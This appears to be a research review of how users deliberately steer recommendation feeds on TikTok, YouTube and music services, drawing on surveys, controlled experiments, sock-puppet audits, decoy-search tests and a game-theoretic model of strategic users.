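The format of the question also matters, because people tick more items on a list than they think to mention in a text box. At least 70% of Pew's active users said yes to each listed step. Only 17 of Haupt and colleagues' 100 respondents gave answers that were coded as explicit feedback, even though liking and following are among the most common things to do on TikTok.

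### Sampling error, recruitment and habit

Chance alone makes the 60% figure imprecise. For a random sample of 100 people, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. For the nine people who worried about clogging their feeds, the interval is about 5% to 16%. If none of the 18 people who gave incomplete responses steered, the 60% figure would fall to about 51%, and if all of them did, it would rise to about 66%.

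These intervals assume random sampling, but Mechanical Turk workers are not a random sample of TikTok users. More than 80% of the respondents were white, and fewer than one in ten were under 30. Since Pew and MTM both found more steering among younger people, a sample that matched TikTok's age mix might have produced a higher figure. But people who earn money from online tasks may think more than most about how websites track them, which would make the figure too high. Nobody has measured the net effect of these two biases.

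Haupt and colleagues tried not to lead their respondents. They ran pilot surveys with ten people at a time and never used the word "strategize". But the question "Which actions do you take" presupposes that people take some, and before reaching it, respondents had written six explanations of why TikTok did or didn't show them something and had imagined using a private mode. Cen and colleagues' participants had just used a music player that they knew was learning from them, and then read two examples of the behaviour the survey asked about. Both surveys probably prompted some people to describe as a strategy something they had done once or twice without much thought.

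But self-reports can also miss some steering that a log of behaviour would record. Someone who has swiped quickly past dull videos for years may do it out of habit without noticing, and so may not report it. In Cen and colleagues' experiment, even participants who said their behaviour hadn't changed used likes and dislikes more if they had learned that the system tracked those buttons.

In a 2025 Euroconsumers survey of 12- to 17-year-olds in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain, which the Lisbon Council summarizes, 42% said they didn't notice that algorithms were shaping their feeds. Teenagers who don't notice the algorithm will find it hard to steer, although some may overlook it on most days and still tap "Not interested" now and then.

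### A plausible range

Based on the surveys, somewhere between a third and two-thirds of users have deliberately tried to change what a feed shows them, with younger people towards the top of that range. The lower figure comes from Pew's survey, which is the oldest and covers only Facebook. The upper figure is the Reuters Institute's for people under 35, and the two academic surveys and the 2025 British poll fall in between. MTM's 94% is plausible as the share of people who have ever used a follow or like button to manage a feed, but that is too broad a measure to estimate strategic behaviour.

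The surveys differ in country, platform and wording, so they can't establish a trend. The share of people who say they deliberately steer their recommendations may have grown from a third in 2018 to a half in 2025.

Haupt and colleagues provide the best available figure for the narrower behaviour of passing up something enjoyable to protect future recommendations, but their nine people in 100 are too few to support a population estimate. The larger surveys mostly measure whether people have ever acted, so someone who muted one account years ago counts the same as someone who rations likes every day. MTM comes closest to measuring frequency, with one in five daily users saying they are always thinking about how their actions affect what they see. This measures attention and doesn't show what share of their clicks and skips they would have made differently if no algorithm had been tracking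 them.

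## What controlled experiments found

Experiments can test whether people behave differently when they think an algorithm is learning from them. Researchers randomly vary what people believe about the algorithm, keep everything else the same, and see whether behaviour changes. Surveys show only that many people say they steer their feeds, and platform logs don't record people's reasons for what they do.

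Cen and colleagues ran an experiment with a music player they built, and found that people's beliefs about the recommender changed their behaviour. The evidence is strong for likes and dislikes but weak for listening time. It is unclear how much of the change was an attempt to get better recommendations.

### The music player

The researchers recruited 750 people through CloudResearch Connect, a service that finds participants for online studies, and preregistered their analysis by filing the plan in advance. They excluded 28 people with technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extreme, which left 657. About 70% of these used Spotify or a similar service at least a few times a week.

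Each participant listened to music for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip, restart or pause each song, or jump to another part of it. In the first session, the researchers told everyone to use the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora, to establish a baseline.

The experiment varied how the algorithm works and whether there would be future recommendations to influence, which both matter to a strategic user but not to a naive one. At the start, half the participants read that the researchers were testing a music discovery algorithm and would ask for feedback on songs it recommended to them. The other half read that the study was about what music the general population likes.

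Before the second session, the researchers also gave each participant one of three instructions. Some read that the algorithm would now give more weight to their likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to their dwell time. The rest read nothing about the algorithm and were told to behave as they would on Spotify. Combined with the two study descriptions, the three instructions produced six groups of about 110 people each (a 3-by-2 design).

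The player drew songs at random for everyone from a bank of 196 popular songs in 16 genres, regardless of what participants did. Every group therefore heard the same mix on average, so differences between groups had to come from the instructions people had read. If the player had really personalized the music, people who pressed like more often might soon have heard better songs and liked even more of them. The researchers could not then have told whether an instruction had changed how people reacted to a song or only which songs they heard.

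Experiments on live platforms rarely allow this separation. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a video platform that changed at most one in 400 of each user's recommendations. Total usage rose by about 2% during the campaign week and night-time usage by nearly 15%, partly because the recommender adapted to the change.

Because the songs were random, participants who tried to steer the player got no result during the sessions, and some may have given up. The experiment could therefore understate how much people steer when they can see it working.

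### Telling people what the algorithm watches

Participants who read that the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes rated 2.9 more songs in the second session than those who learned nothing about it (standard error 0.7). Those who read that it tracked dwell time rated 3.0 fewer (standard error 0.7). The likes group rated 11.7 songs on average and the dwell-time group 6.4, a ratio of 1.83. This difference appears as 80% more in the paper's text and as 1.9 times in its abstract.

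The fall in button use in the dwell-time group is more revealing, because that group's instruction didn't mention the buttons. People who knew nothing about the algorithm used the buttons more, presumably because they assumed that ratings count, as they do on Spotify. Those who learned that the algorithm focused on dwell time seem to have decided that ratings were less worthwhile.

The instruction affected whether some people used the buttons at all. In an analysis that was not preregistered, 15% of people given no information rated at most one song, compared with 4% in the likes group and 23% in the dwell-time group.

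The results for dwell time were weaker. People who use dwell time as a signal should stay longer on songs they want more of and leave others sooner, which would make their dwell times more varied without necessarily changing the average. Compared with people given no information, variation was about 17% higher in the dwell-time group and about 16% lower in the likes group, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for testing several outcomes (p = 0.06 for both). Neither instruction clearly changed average dwell time or the number of fast skips (those within the first five seconds of a song).

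### Expecting recommendations

People who expected personal recommendations were more active on every measure. The table shows how much this expectation added to each type of action, with standard errors in brackets. "Other clicks" covers pausing, going back and jumping within a song.

| Action | Everyone | Over 35 | Under 35 | Frequent Spotify users | Infrequent Spotify users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
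| Likes and dislikes | +3.6 (0.7) | +4.4 (1.0) | +2.7 (1.1) | +4.7 (0.9) | +1.5 (1.1) |
| Fast skips | +3.0 (1.0) | +1.3 (1.3) | +5.6 (1.6) | +4.2 (1.3) | +0.9 (1.5) |
| Other clicks | +6.9 (2.6) | +12.6 (3.6) | +2.7 (4.3) | +9.8 (3.3) | +0.1 (4.4) |

They also spent roughly a quarter less time on each song. Cen and colleagues interpret this as people training the algorithm, giving up some listening pleasure to get through more songs and provide more feedback.

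But someone who moves on sooner hears more songs in five minutes and has more chances to press like. The paper's appendix also analyses the share of songs that people rated. Its coefficients imply that people who expected recommendations rated about 54% of the songs they heard, compared with 50% for the others, a difference that is not statistically significant. Much of the increase of 3.6 ratings therefore seems to come from hearing more songs.

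The instructions about the algorithm still had a large effect on the share of songs people rated, which was about 65% in the likes group, 51% in the group given no information and 39% in the dwell-time group. So the instructions changed how people responded to each song, whereas the promise of recommendations mostly made them go through songs faster. They may have sped up to train the algorithm, but people who think they are in a study of music discovery may also just feel like browsing.

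The experiment showed no consistent age gap in steering, although the researchers had expected younger participants to steer more, as Pew and MTM found in their surveys. When participants expected recommendations, those under 35 increased their fast skips more than older participants did (p = 0.03), while those over 35 seemed to rely more on the buttons. Both groups responded to the instructions about likes and dwell time.

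Frequent Spotify users increased their ratings more than infrequent users did (p = 0.03), perhaps because they care more about getting good recommendations. However, only two of the six subgroup differences in the table reach the usual 5% threshold. The researchers had also planned to compare participants by age and TikTok use, but they recruited only 72 people under 25 and accidentally left the TikTok question out of the survey.

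### Were participants just being helpful?

Participants in any experiment may guess what the researchers hope to see and then do it, which psychologists call a demand effect. A participant who reads that the algorithm will give more weight to likes could easily take this as a request to press like more often.

Cen and colleagues argue that demand effects, where participants do what they think the researchers want, can't explain their results, partly because the promise of recommendations also changed behaviour. Each participant saw only one description of the study, which didn't say which actions the algorithm tracked, so participants would have found it hard to guess what the researchers hoped to see. This helps, but even without knowing about the other group, participants could have suspected that researchers testing an algorithm that learns from interactions wanted a lot of activity.

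They also point out that people changed behaviours that their instructions never mentioned. The drop in ratings in the dwell-time group is a good example. Their other example is a "significant" change in dwell-time variation in the likes group, but they report in their results section that it was not significant after correction.

In the later version of their paper, Cen and colleagues excluded likes and dislikes from their count of clicks and found no significant effect of the instructions on the rest. An earlier draft seemed to offer more support because it reported a significant effect on clicks in general, but that count included likes and dislikes.

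The remaining result, the drop in ratings, is hard to explain as obedience, because a participant eager to please would have varied their listening time, and the dwell-time group did this only slightly. But people who were thinking about how long to listen may have forgotten about the buttons.

The researchers' last argument against demand effects is that participants of different ages steered in different ways despite identical instructions. They write that younger people who expected recommendations used more fast skips and fewer likes, and that older people did the opposite. But their figures show that younger people also rated more songs, though the increase was smaller. Age differences wouldn't rule out demand effects anyway, since younger and older people may have different ideas of how to be helpful.

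A bigger puzzle is that the instructions affected people about equally whether or not they expected recommendations. In the researchers' model, someone who will never receive a recommendation has no reason to care what the algorithm tracks. The experiment was too small to rule out a real difference, since the 95% confidence interval includes an extra effect roughly as large as the average effect of the likes instruction. But if both groups did respond equally, something other than the promise of recommendations was motivating them. They may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, following a habit from Spotify, or trying to have their tastes counted in a study of what the public likes.

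### Training an algorithm at a cost

Other experiments make habit and public-spiritedness more plausible explanations. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Participants played 24 rounds as the second player, with $10 to split each time, and received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer could therefore cost them 15 cents, whereas pressing like in a music player costs nothing.

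In the first experiment, 110 participants read that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and 103 read nothing about training. Those training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers, defined as $3 or less.

The second experiment added a group who were told that only other people would face the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves, which suggests that participants were not rejecting offers only to get better ones later. Some of the effect may have come from feeling watched, because everyone training an AI saw a webcam icon and a reminder in every round, while the control group saw neither.

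People can also keep behaving differently after the reason for it is gone. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, invited participants back to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept their changed behaviour. If people carry habits over from Spotify in the same way, they might respond to information about an algorithm even when they expect nothing from the algorithm.

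People do not always train an algorithm to their own advantage. In experiments reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. They rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have earned money and taught the AI to accept low offers from them.

These experiments show that people will change their behaviour to influence a learning system even when they gain nothing, so the equal response in Cen and colleagues' experiment need not be a demand effect. A model of strategic users who maximize their own future enjoyment is therefore too narrow for some of the people who change their behaviour. However, the experiments used games about fairness, and people may care less about what a music service learns.

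### Reacting to what the system does

Cen and colleagues changed only what people read, but a few years earlier Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues (*The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation*, 2020) had changed how the system itself responded. Their 567 participants had five minutes to build a reading list for a flight, using a news site with a panel of recommended articles. The panel updated after every like in some versions, only after every third like in others, and never in one.

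People pressed like most when the panel updated after every third like, averaging 7.5 and 8.5 likes in the two versions that worked this way. The average was around 4.8 when the panel updated immediately or never changed. Total engagement, which also counted additions to the reading list and long hovers over the like button, was similar in every version, so the extra likes don't seem to reflect greater interest in the articles.

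The researchers also watched 11 people use the site in a lab. One who had pressed like more often said they were "trying to get my recommendations to change". This explanation fits the finding that likes didn't rise when the panel never changed, since extra likes would have had no effect on it.

In other versions, people could hover over the like button to preview how a like would change their recommendations, and they were then less likely to press it. One lab participant was reluctant to like a hip hop song on everyday services because the system "might assume I am a hip hop fan."

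This experiment is closer to real use, because people learned how the site worked partly by using it. But the versions also differed in which recommendations people saw and when, so it can't isolate the effect of beliefs as cleanly as an experiment with random songs can.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the music-player experiment, or a field experiment that randomly varies what users of a real platform believe about its ranking system. In a related lab study, Schleef (2026) varied the algorithm itself and found that people chose better options when the algorithm served only their interests than when it was biased. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) follows up on strategic behaviour, but it relies on what people and AI simulations of them report doing.

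A field experiment would be particularly useful because Cen and colleagues told participants what the algorithm tracked, while users of real services mostly have to guess. The researchers suspect that steering is even more common on TikTok, where people are more aware of the algorithm, but they tested only music.

### Honest signals and false ones

Participants who rated more songs may still have rated them sincerely, for example by starting to use the like button for songs they enjoyed. Cen and colleagues couldn't check how many ratings were sincere, because they counted likes and dislikes together and had no independent measure of what participants thought of each song.

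During the experiment, some participants gave ratings that didn't reflect their tastes. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Another did the same despite being "not really crazy about them", hoping to push the algorithm towards rock. These comments don't show how common this was.

Even if all the other ratings were sincere, the experiment contradicts the exogeneity assumption. Similar groups of people heard the same mix of songs on the same player, and one group rated 83% more of them than the other because of a few words about the algorithm.

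The average effects also don't show how many people changed their behaviour. An increase of 2.9 ratings could mean that everyone rated about three more songs, or that one person in five rated about 15 more. But 23% of the dwell-time group rated at most one song, compared with 4% of the likes group, so at least 19% of people would have behaved differently under the two instructions, give or take about 6 percentage points for sampling error. The true share could be much higher. When the researchers asked afterwards, nearly half of the participants described steering in everyday life.

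It is also unclear whether people who gave the algorithm more signals got songs they liked better. According to the earlier draft, participants who expected recommendations received three at the end and gave feedback on them, but the researchers included this step only to keep their promise and didn't analyse the feedback.

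## What logs and audits show about whether steering works

A platform's log can't distinguish a skip meant to steer the feed from one made out of boredom, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a TikTok user would watch more than a tenth of a video. Using data on the video's content, the time and the viewer, the model was right about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Strategic skips may account for some of the errors, but also for some of the correct predictions, since a person who skips every cooking video to keep cooking out of her feed is easy to predict.

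Outside researchers also see less than the platform does. European law lets people download their own records, and some donate them to research. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) argues for using these records because people describe their own online behaviour unreliably and data collected from public pages mostly cover popular videos. But TikTok's file lists only a link and a time for each video, so researchers have to estimate watch time from the gap before the next one. In one analysis, Masood and colleagues discarded any video that seemed to have played for more than three times its length, because the person had probably walked away. That rule would also discard videos that people left playing on purpose, as Ingrid did with videos about Gaza.

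Researchers can address this problem by asking donors about particular skips in their records, or by observing what happens when a platform changes its rules. If a service announces that likes no longer affect recommendations, people who pressed like to steer have a reason to stop, while people who pressed it out of appreciation don't. X created such an opportunity when it published its ranking weights in August 2026, but it has since changed the weights as well, which would make the results harder to interpret.

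The most common approach is a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers run scripted accounts on a live platform. They can test whether a tactic such as skipping works by measuring how the feed changes afterward. They can't learn why people skip, because a scripted account has no tastes.

### Skipping and "Not interested" on TikTok

Most audits compare accounts that have seen different videos, so some of the difference between their feeds may come from their histories. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this by cloning accounts. They recorded the data TikTok's Android app sent about the videos one account had watched, then sent the same data from new accounts. In a check of the method, four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original, and considerably more than three fresh accounts did.

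The study covered three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting) with five runs each, and each run had three phases of 200 videos. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, then scrolled through its For You feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest. ChatGPT classified videos as on or off topic from their descriptions, hashtags and similar text. The feed adapted quickly. A fresh account that skipped everything saw 17 cooking videos in 200, while the account that had shown an interest saw 89. For sports betting the numbers were 3 and 89, and for fitness 3 and 76.

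In the second phase, clones of the interested account tried to remove the topic from their recommendations. A separate test with cooking videos gives the clearest effect sizes because some clones kept watching them for comparison. Each row of the table combines two accounts and 400 videos.

| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
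| Skipped them within two seconds | 16% |
| Watched them, then tapped "Not interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping cut cooking videos by about half, and "Not interested" cut them by 84%, to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from a fresh account's. Cooking videos made up 4.75% of what the two accounts using the button saw, or about ten in 200 for each, so each account can have tapped it only about ten times.

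Those accounts had also watched each video before rejecting it. Watching usually brings more of the same, so tapping "Not interested" evidently had a stronger effect than watching. This supports advice from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who wrote in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people who can't resist a trashy video should watch it and then tap "Not interested". In his own use of the app, he had found this more effective than scrolling past.

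"Not interested" left significantly fewer on-topic videos than skipping in ten of the 15 full runs, and about as many in the other five. The scripted accounts were more persistent than most people would be, since they responded in the same way to every on-topic video they recognized. But they had no new interest to replace the old one, so someone who gives up cooking videos and takes up snowboarding might change her feed faster than they did. Kaplan and colleagues add that a statistically significant drop can still disappoint a user who expected the topic to disappear.

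### When an account starts watching again

In the third phase, some clones went back to watching videos on the topic while their twins kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when a clone that went back received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| Earlier tactic | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 11 of 15 |
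| "Not interested" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 15 |

These counts are probably too low. The researchers compared one account with one other and required 99% confidence, so even a rise from 6 to 16 on-topic videos in 200 would not have counted.

The experiment didn't test whether topics creep back once a person stops objecting to them, though the word "relapse" may suggest it did. The accounts went from rejecting every on-topic video to watching every one. None simply stopped rejecting cooking videos and treated them like any others, which is probably what most people do. Someone who takes up cooking again would want the feed to adjust, but someone trying to give up betting might want her earlier rejections to still work after an evening's lapse, and in some runs they didn't.

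"Not interested" may have lasted better partly because it worked better at first. An account that gets only a few on-topic videos has few chances to show renewed interest. If so, those videos might return much faster for a person who also searched for the topic or opened videos that friends sent her, neither of which the accounts did.

### YouTube's buttons

The best-known test of feed controls is *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a Mozilla study of YouTube that used data from volunteers who had installed Mozilla's browser extension. According to Mozilla, 22,722 people took part and the data covered about 568 million recommended videos.

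The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. According to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*, pressing it sent YouTube a "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history" signal, depending on the volunteer's test group, and sent nothing for a control group. Everyone saw the same button, so differences between the groups should reflect YouTube's response rather than the volunteers' beliefs about each control.

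YouTube's feedback buttons had modest effects. Screen Rant reports that "Dislike" prevented 12% of unwanted recommendations and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. In the accompanying survey, 39.3% of participants said their recommendations hadn't changed at all, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) point out in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* that the volunteers may have distorted the results by continuing to watch videos like the ones they had rejected, or by also pressing YouTube's own buttons. To avoid this, the researchers repeated the test with scripted accounts in August 2022. Each of 140 accounts watched 40 videos on one of four topics (the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right) and then used one tactic 40 times. One account failed.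 The table shows the average change in the topic's share of the YouTube homepage.

| Tactic | Average change on the homepage |
|---|---|
| Tap "Not interested" on recommended videos | −88% |
| Delete watched videos from the history | −77% |
| Tap "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Dislike videos already watched | −45% |
| Watch politically neutral news instead | −38% |
| Open recommended videos and dislike them | −30% |
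| Only refresh the page | +32% (not significant) |

The individual figures are rough because each combination of tactic and topic is based on five accounts with ten recommendations each. Still, "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" were the only tactics that produced a significant drop for all four topics.

The ranking differs from Mozilla's, where "Don't recommend channel" did best. This may be partly because that button does little beyond blocking the chosen channel. In Liu and colleagues' test, it removed nearly everything from the rejected channels, but other channels on the same topic still supplied between 16% and 24% of the homepage. "Not interested" also reduced recommendations from channels that the account had never rejected. A volunteer who wanted to get rid of one irritating channel could have been happy with "Don't recommend channel", while someone tired of a whole subject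 would need "Not interested".

None of the tactics had a significant effect on the list of suggestions YouTube shows beside a playing video. Liu and colleagues think that list depends mainly on the video itself. A person can clear a subject from her homepage and still see a column of suggestions about it as soon as she opens one video on that subject. This may help explain why so many of Mozilla's volunteers saw no change.

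Only the platforms can count how often people press these buttons, but Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults and weighted the answers to match YouTube's adult users. About 44% didn't know that "Not interested" existed. Among those who knew of it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to try to stop them. If awareness is similar among everyone who gets unwanted recommendations, a little under half of them have used "Not interested", the tactic that worked best. Nearly everyone knew about "Dislike", but only 38% of the equivalent group had used it for this purpose. Those who had done so rated it 2.5 out of 5 for effectiveness, compared with ratings of 3.4 for "Not interested" and 4.1 for "Don't recommend channel". People who use the buttons seem to realize that "Dislike" is weak.

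### Likes, shares and follows

The accounts in Kaplan and colleagues' study never liked a video or followed a creator, because the researchers wanted to limit the accounts' influence on other people's feeds. Evidence on likes and follows comes mostly from donated data, which is harder to interpret.

Masood and colleagues collected TikTok histories from 100 people and analysed the content of 2.65 million videos. They used an AI model to turn each video's pictures and sound into a list of numbers, then compressed each list to 100 numbers. The distance between two lists measures how different the videos are. In one example, two gaming videos were 28 units apart, and each was about 58 units from a concert video. They also sorted the videos into 100 groups of similar content. When they showed 22 people two pairs of videos, with one pair taken from a single group, the participants picked that pair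 as more alike 85% of the time.

They used these distances to test a common folk theory that liking or sharing a video immediately brings more similar videos. If so, the videos after a like should be closer to the liked video than those before it. Across about 83,000 likes, the next ten videos were instead an average of 4.6 units further from the liked video than the previous ten. With 100 videos on each side, the gap was 0.35 units. About 40,000 shares showed the same pattern.

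This is good evidence against a large, instant response to likes, but weaker evidence that likes do nothing. As Masood and colleagues suggest, people may tend to press like after several similar videos in a row, and such runs eventually end. Without the like, the next ten videos might have been even less similar to the liked one. The researchers also noticed that TikTok's website loads videos in batches of 5 to 11. If the app works similarly, TikTok had already chosen many of the next ten videos when the person pressed like. Researchers could settle the question with a pair of cloned accounts by liking a video on only one of them.

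The test also doesn't cover slow effects. The donors watched an average of 332 videos a day, so even the longest comparison covers less than a third of a day's viewing after each like. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) looked at a longer stretch, the first 1,000 videos in the records of 220 donors. They labelled a video as personalized if it matched the person's earlier activity in at least one of seven ways. For example, a video counted if the person had liked any of the previous 50 videos that shared a hashtag with it.

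Slightly more than half of the videos were labeled as matching the user's known interests. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, 20% still matched by chance. Allowing for this, they estimate that TikTok was acting on known interests in 30% to 50% of recommendations.

They then compared the quarter of users with the most personalized feeds and the quarter with the least.

| Average | Most personalized | Least personalized |
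|---|---|---|
| Videos the user liked | 14% | 3% |
| Videos from accounts the user followed | 30% | 2% |
| Share of each video watched | 93% | 84% |
| Videos skipped within a second | 11% | 9% |

Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that follows and likes are the main drivers of personalization on TikTok, but their measure is partly circular. A video could count as personalized because it resembled one the user had liked, so someone who likes a lot of videos would have more matches even if likes had no effect on the feed. The result for follows has a similar problem, and people also tend to follow creators the feed already shows them.

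The small difference in skipping is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' results. Two people who skip equally often can send quite different signals if one skips at random and the other skips only cooking videos.

Earlier tests also gave conflicting results about likes. Vombatkere and colleagues cite an audit by Boeker and Urman in which following had the largest effect and liking the second largest, while Narayanan cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found TikTok ignored the heart button. The evidence that watching has an effect is stronger than the evidence for following or liking. When Kaplan and colleagues checked their cloning method, an account that only watched cooking videos, without searching for or liking them, soon received far more of them than a fresh account did.

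The results support users' folk theory of personal engagement, at least where engagement means watching. They count against the belief that the feed reacts at once to every like, which should reassure people who fear that one stray like will transform their feed. That reassurance doesn't extend to lingering on the wrong video, which Masood and colleagues didn't test in this way.

### Decoy searches and clicks

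Some people try to hide an interest by mixing in false signals, like the YouTube user who liked videos they disliked. The closest experiments are on search engines. *It wasn't me! Plausible Deniability in Web Search* (Mac Aonghusa and Leith, 2016) tested Google with scripted searches on eleven topics, most of them sensitive, such as bankruptcy, prostate cancer and gambling addiction.

After every few searches, the script entered a vague phrase such as "help and advice" and recorded the adverts. Since the phrase stayed the same, any change in the adverts had to come from what Google had inferred from the session. A simple program then used the words in the adverts to predict whether the session was about a sensitive topic. The script ran 21,861 of these vague searches over six weeks.

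| What the script added to the sensitive searches | Adverts that gave the topic away |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% |
| One random popular search for each sensitive one | 99% |
| Three random popular searches for each sensitive one | 99.5% |
| Clicks only on irrelevant results | 99% |
| Clicks on every result | 91% |
| Three or four searches on one dull topic for each sensitive one | 0% |

Random decoys didn't help, and clicking on everything helped only a little. Adding a second, coherent interest, such as buying a car or planning a holiday in France, did work. Mac Aonghusa and Leith suggest that Google learned this second interest and ignored the isolated sensitive searches in between.

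The 0% should be treated with caution, because in the sessions with a dull topic the script made only one sensitive search before each test phrase, compared with three to five in the others. The adverts may have stayed free of the sensitive topic partly because Google had fewer sensitive searches to use. Advert space is also limited, so car adverts, which the user still has to see, can displace debt adverts even if Google's profile of the user still includes debt.

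Software that produces decoys automatically has also had limited success. TrackMeNot is a browser extension that sends fake searches in the background, and GooPIR adds misleading words to real ones. Mac Aonghusa and Leith cite an attack that compared searches with what an observer already knew about the user, and identified 45% of TrackMeNot queries and 52% of GooPIR ones. All of these tests are at least ten years old, and the two researchers expected search engines to get better at detecting decoys.

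Nobody ran these tests on a video feed, but they suggest that scattered false likes are a poor way to hide a real interest. A consistent false interest should work better, but it would also fill more of the feed with things the person doesn't want.

### How long the effects last

Both of the main audits measured effects over hours. 200 videos is less than two-thirds of what Masood and colleagues' donors watched in a day. Liu and colleagues' accounts finished the whole experiment in less than six hours on average. Nobody has shown how tapping "Not interested" ten times affects a feed a month later.

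Over longer periods, feeds change a lot without any steering. On a typical day, Masood and colleagues' donors saw videos from about 52 of the 100 content groups but spent half their viewing time on five. About four of those five groups changed from one day to the next. Some of this is chance, since 332 videos spread over 52 groups is only about six per group, and a couple of long videos can move a group into the top five. Whatever the cause, if a user rejects a topic on Monday and sees less of it on Tuesday, the topic might well have faded anyway.

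This makes it easy to believe in tactics that don't work, especially ones people repeat for as long as a topic bothers them, because they will usually stop around the time the topic goes away.

Taking a break and opening a second account, two tactics from the interviews, remain largely untested. None of these studies measured the effect of taking a break. Second accounts look more promising, since fresh accounts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment started with few videos on the chosen topics. But before creating each account, the researchers wiped the app's data and reset the phone's advertising identifier to keep TikTok from linking the new account to earlier ones. Someone who opens a second account on her usual phone without these steps may not get such a clean start.

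Repeatedly using "Not interested" is the best-supported way to remove a topic. It cut recommendations of the topic by more than four-fifths on both TikTok and the YouTube homepage. Skipping is about half as effective on TikTok, and its effects disappeared more often once the account began watching again. Searching for a topic and then watching what appears can raise it from almost nothing to more than a third of a TikTok feed within 200 videos. Whether someone wants to remove a topic or add one, what they watch afterwards probably matters more than how strongly they signalled at the start.

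## What a model infers from one strategic user

When some of a person's clicks are attempts to influence the feed, a model can recommend the right things to her and still be wrong about her tastes. Game theory can show when this happens, because researchers who use it must spell out what the user and the platform each know and want. Cen and colleagues (2023) prove several results about a game between one user and one platform. Two papers from 2025 examine the same relationship from the user's side, including the downsides of steering for her.

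### The game

The platform moves first. It chooses a finite set of user models, each of which gives the probability of every possible response to every item. Its belief about the user assigns a probability to each model, and it also chooses an algorithm that turns this belief into recommendations. The user knows all of this before she decides how to behave.

The two then interact many times. The platform recommends an item, the user responds, both collect a payoff, and the platform updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

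new probability of a model = old probability × probability of the user's response under that model, divided by the sum of the same product over all models

A strategic user works out what the platform will eventually infer from each way she could behave, then chooses the behavior with the best long-run payoff. If a behavior could lead the platform to any of several beliefs, she assumes it will reach the one that is worst for her. She doesn't care how long this takes, so the platform can't discourage her by waiting longer to learn from new clicks.

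The paper's main example is a film service with three models of a viewer: she clicks only on horror, only on comedy, or on anything. Suppose a click on a comedy has a probability of 0.05 under "only horror" and 0.95 under "clicks on anything". A single comedy click multiplies the odds of "clicks on anything" against "only horror" by 19. If the platform had assigned the two models equal probability, it now assigns 95% to "clicks on anything". If it had assigned 95% to "only horror", that falls to 50%.

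Ignoring a comedy shifts the odds by 19 to 1 the other way. With these numbers, if a horror fan clicks on one comedy and ignores the next, the odds return to where they started, so she loses little by clicking. Not clicking would matter much more if she enjoyed over half of the comedies she was shown.

Cen and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the "only horror" model gives a comedy click zero probability. One such click rules that model out permanently, so a horror fan who enjoys a single comedy is better off not clicking on it.

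### When steering also helps the platform

As a numerical example of the harsher version, suppose the service has ten horror films and ten comedies. Mia enjoys five of the horror films and one comedy. She gains 1 by clicking on a film she enjoys, loses 1 by clicking on one she dislikes, and gains nothing by ignoring a film. The platform gains 1 from every click. It recommends films in proportion to its estimated probability that she will click on them, apart from a small random share not shown in the table.

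| What Mia clicks on | Model the platform settles on | Her feed | Clicks per 100 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything she enjoys | Clicks on anything | Half horror, half comedy | 30 |
| Only the horror films she enjoys | Only horror | All horror | 50 |
| Only the comedy she enjoys | Only comedy | All comedy | 10 |

Mia gives up a comedy she likes to get a better feed. The platform also gains, because she clicks on 50 of every 100 recommendations instead of 30. Its inference about her is false, but it produces better recommendations than the most accurate inference its three models allow.

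If steering raises Mia's payoff above what she would get as a naive viewer, the platform's payoff rises by at least as much. Mia's payoff is her clicks on films she enjoys minus her clicks on films she dislikes, while the platform's payoff is her total clicks. A naive viewer never clicks on films she dislikes, so her payoff equals the platform's. Any clicks Mia makes on disliked films while steering lower her payoff but raise the platform's.

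The argument holds only if the platform keeps its algorithm and models fixed and its payoffs are closely aligned with the user's. Cen and colleagues prove the result for a user and platform with identical payoffs, and for cases like Mia's, where the payoffs differ only in sign for items the user dislikes. If the platform earned money from viewing time and Mia steered towards shorter videos, she could benefit while the platform lost revenue.

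Mia benefits from steering only because none of the three models fits her. If she enjoyed only horror, clicking honestly would already get her an all-horror feed. She would also gain nothing from steering if she enjoyed the same share of both genres.

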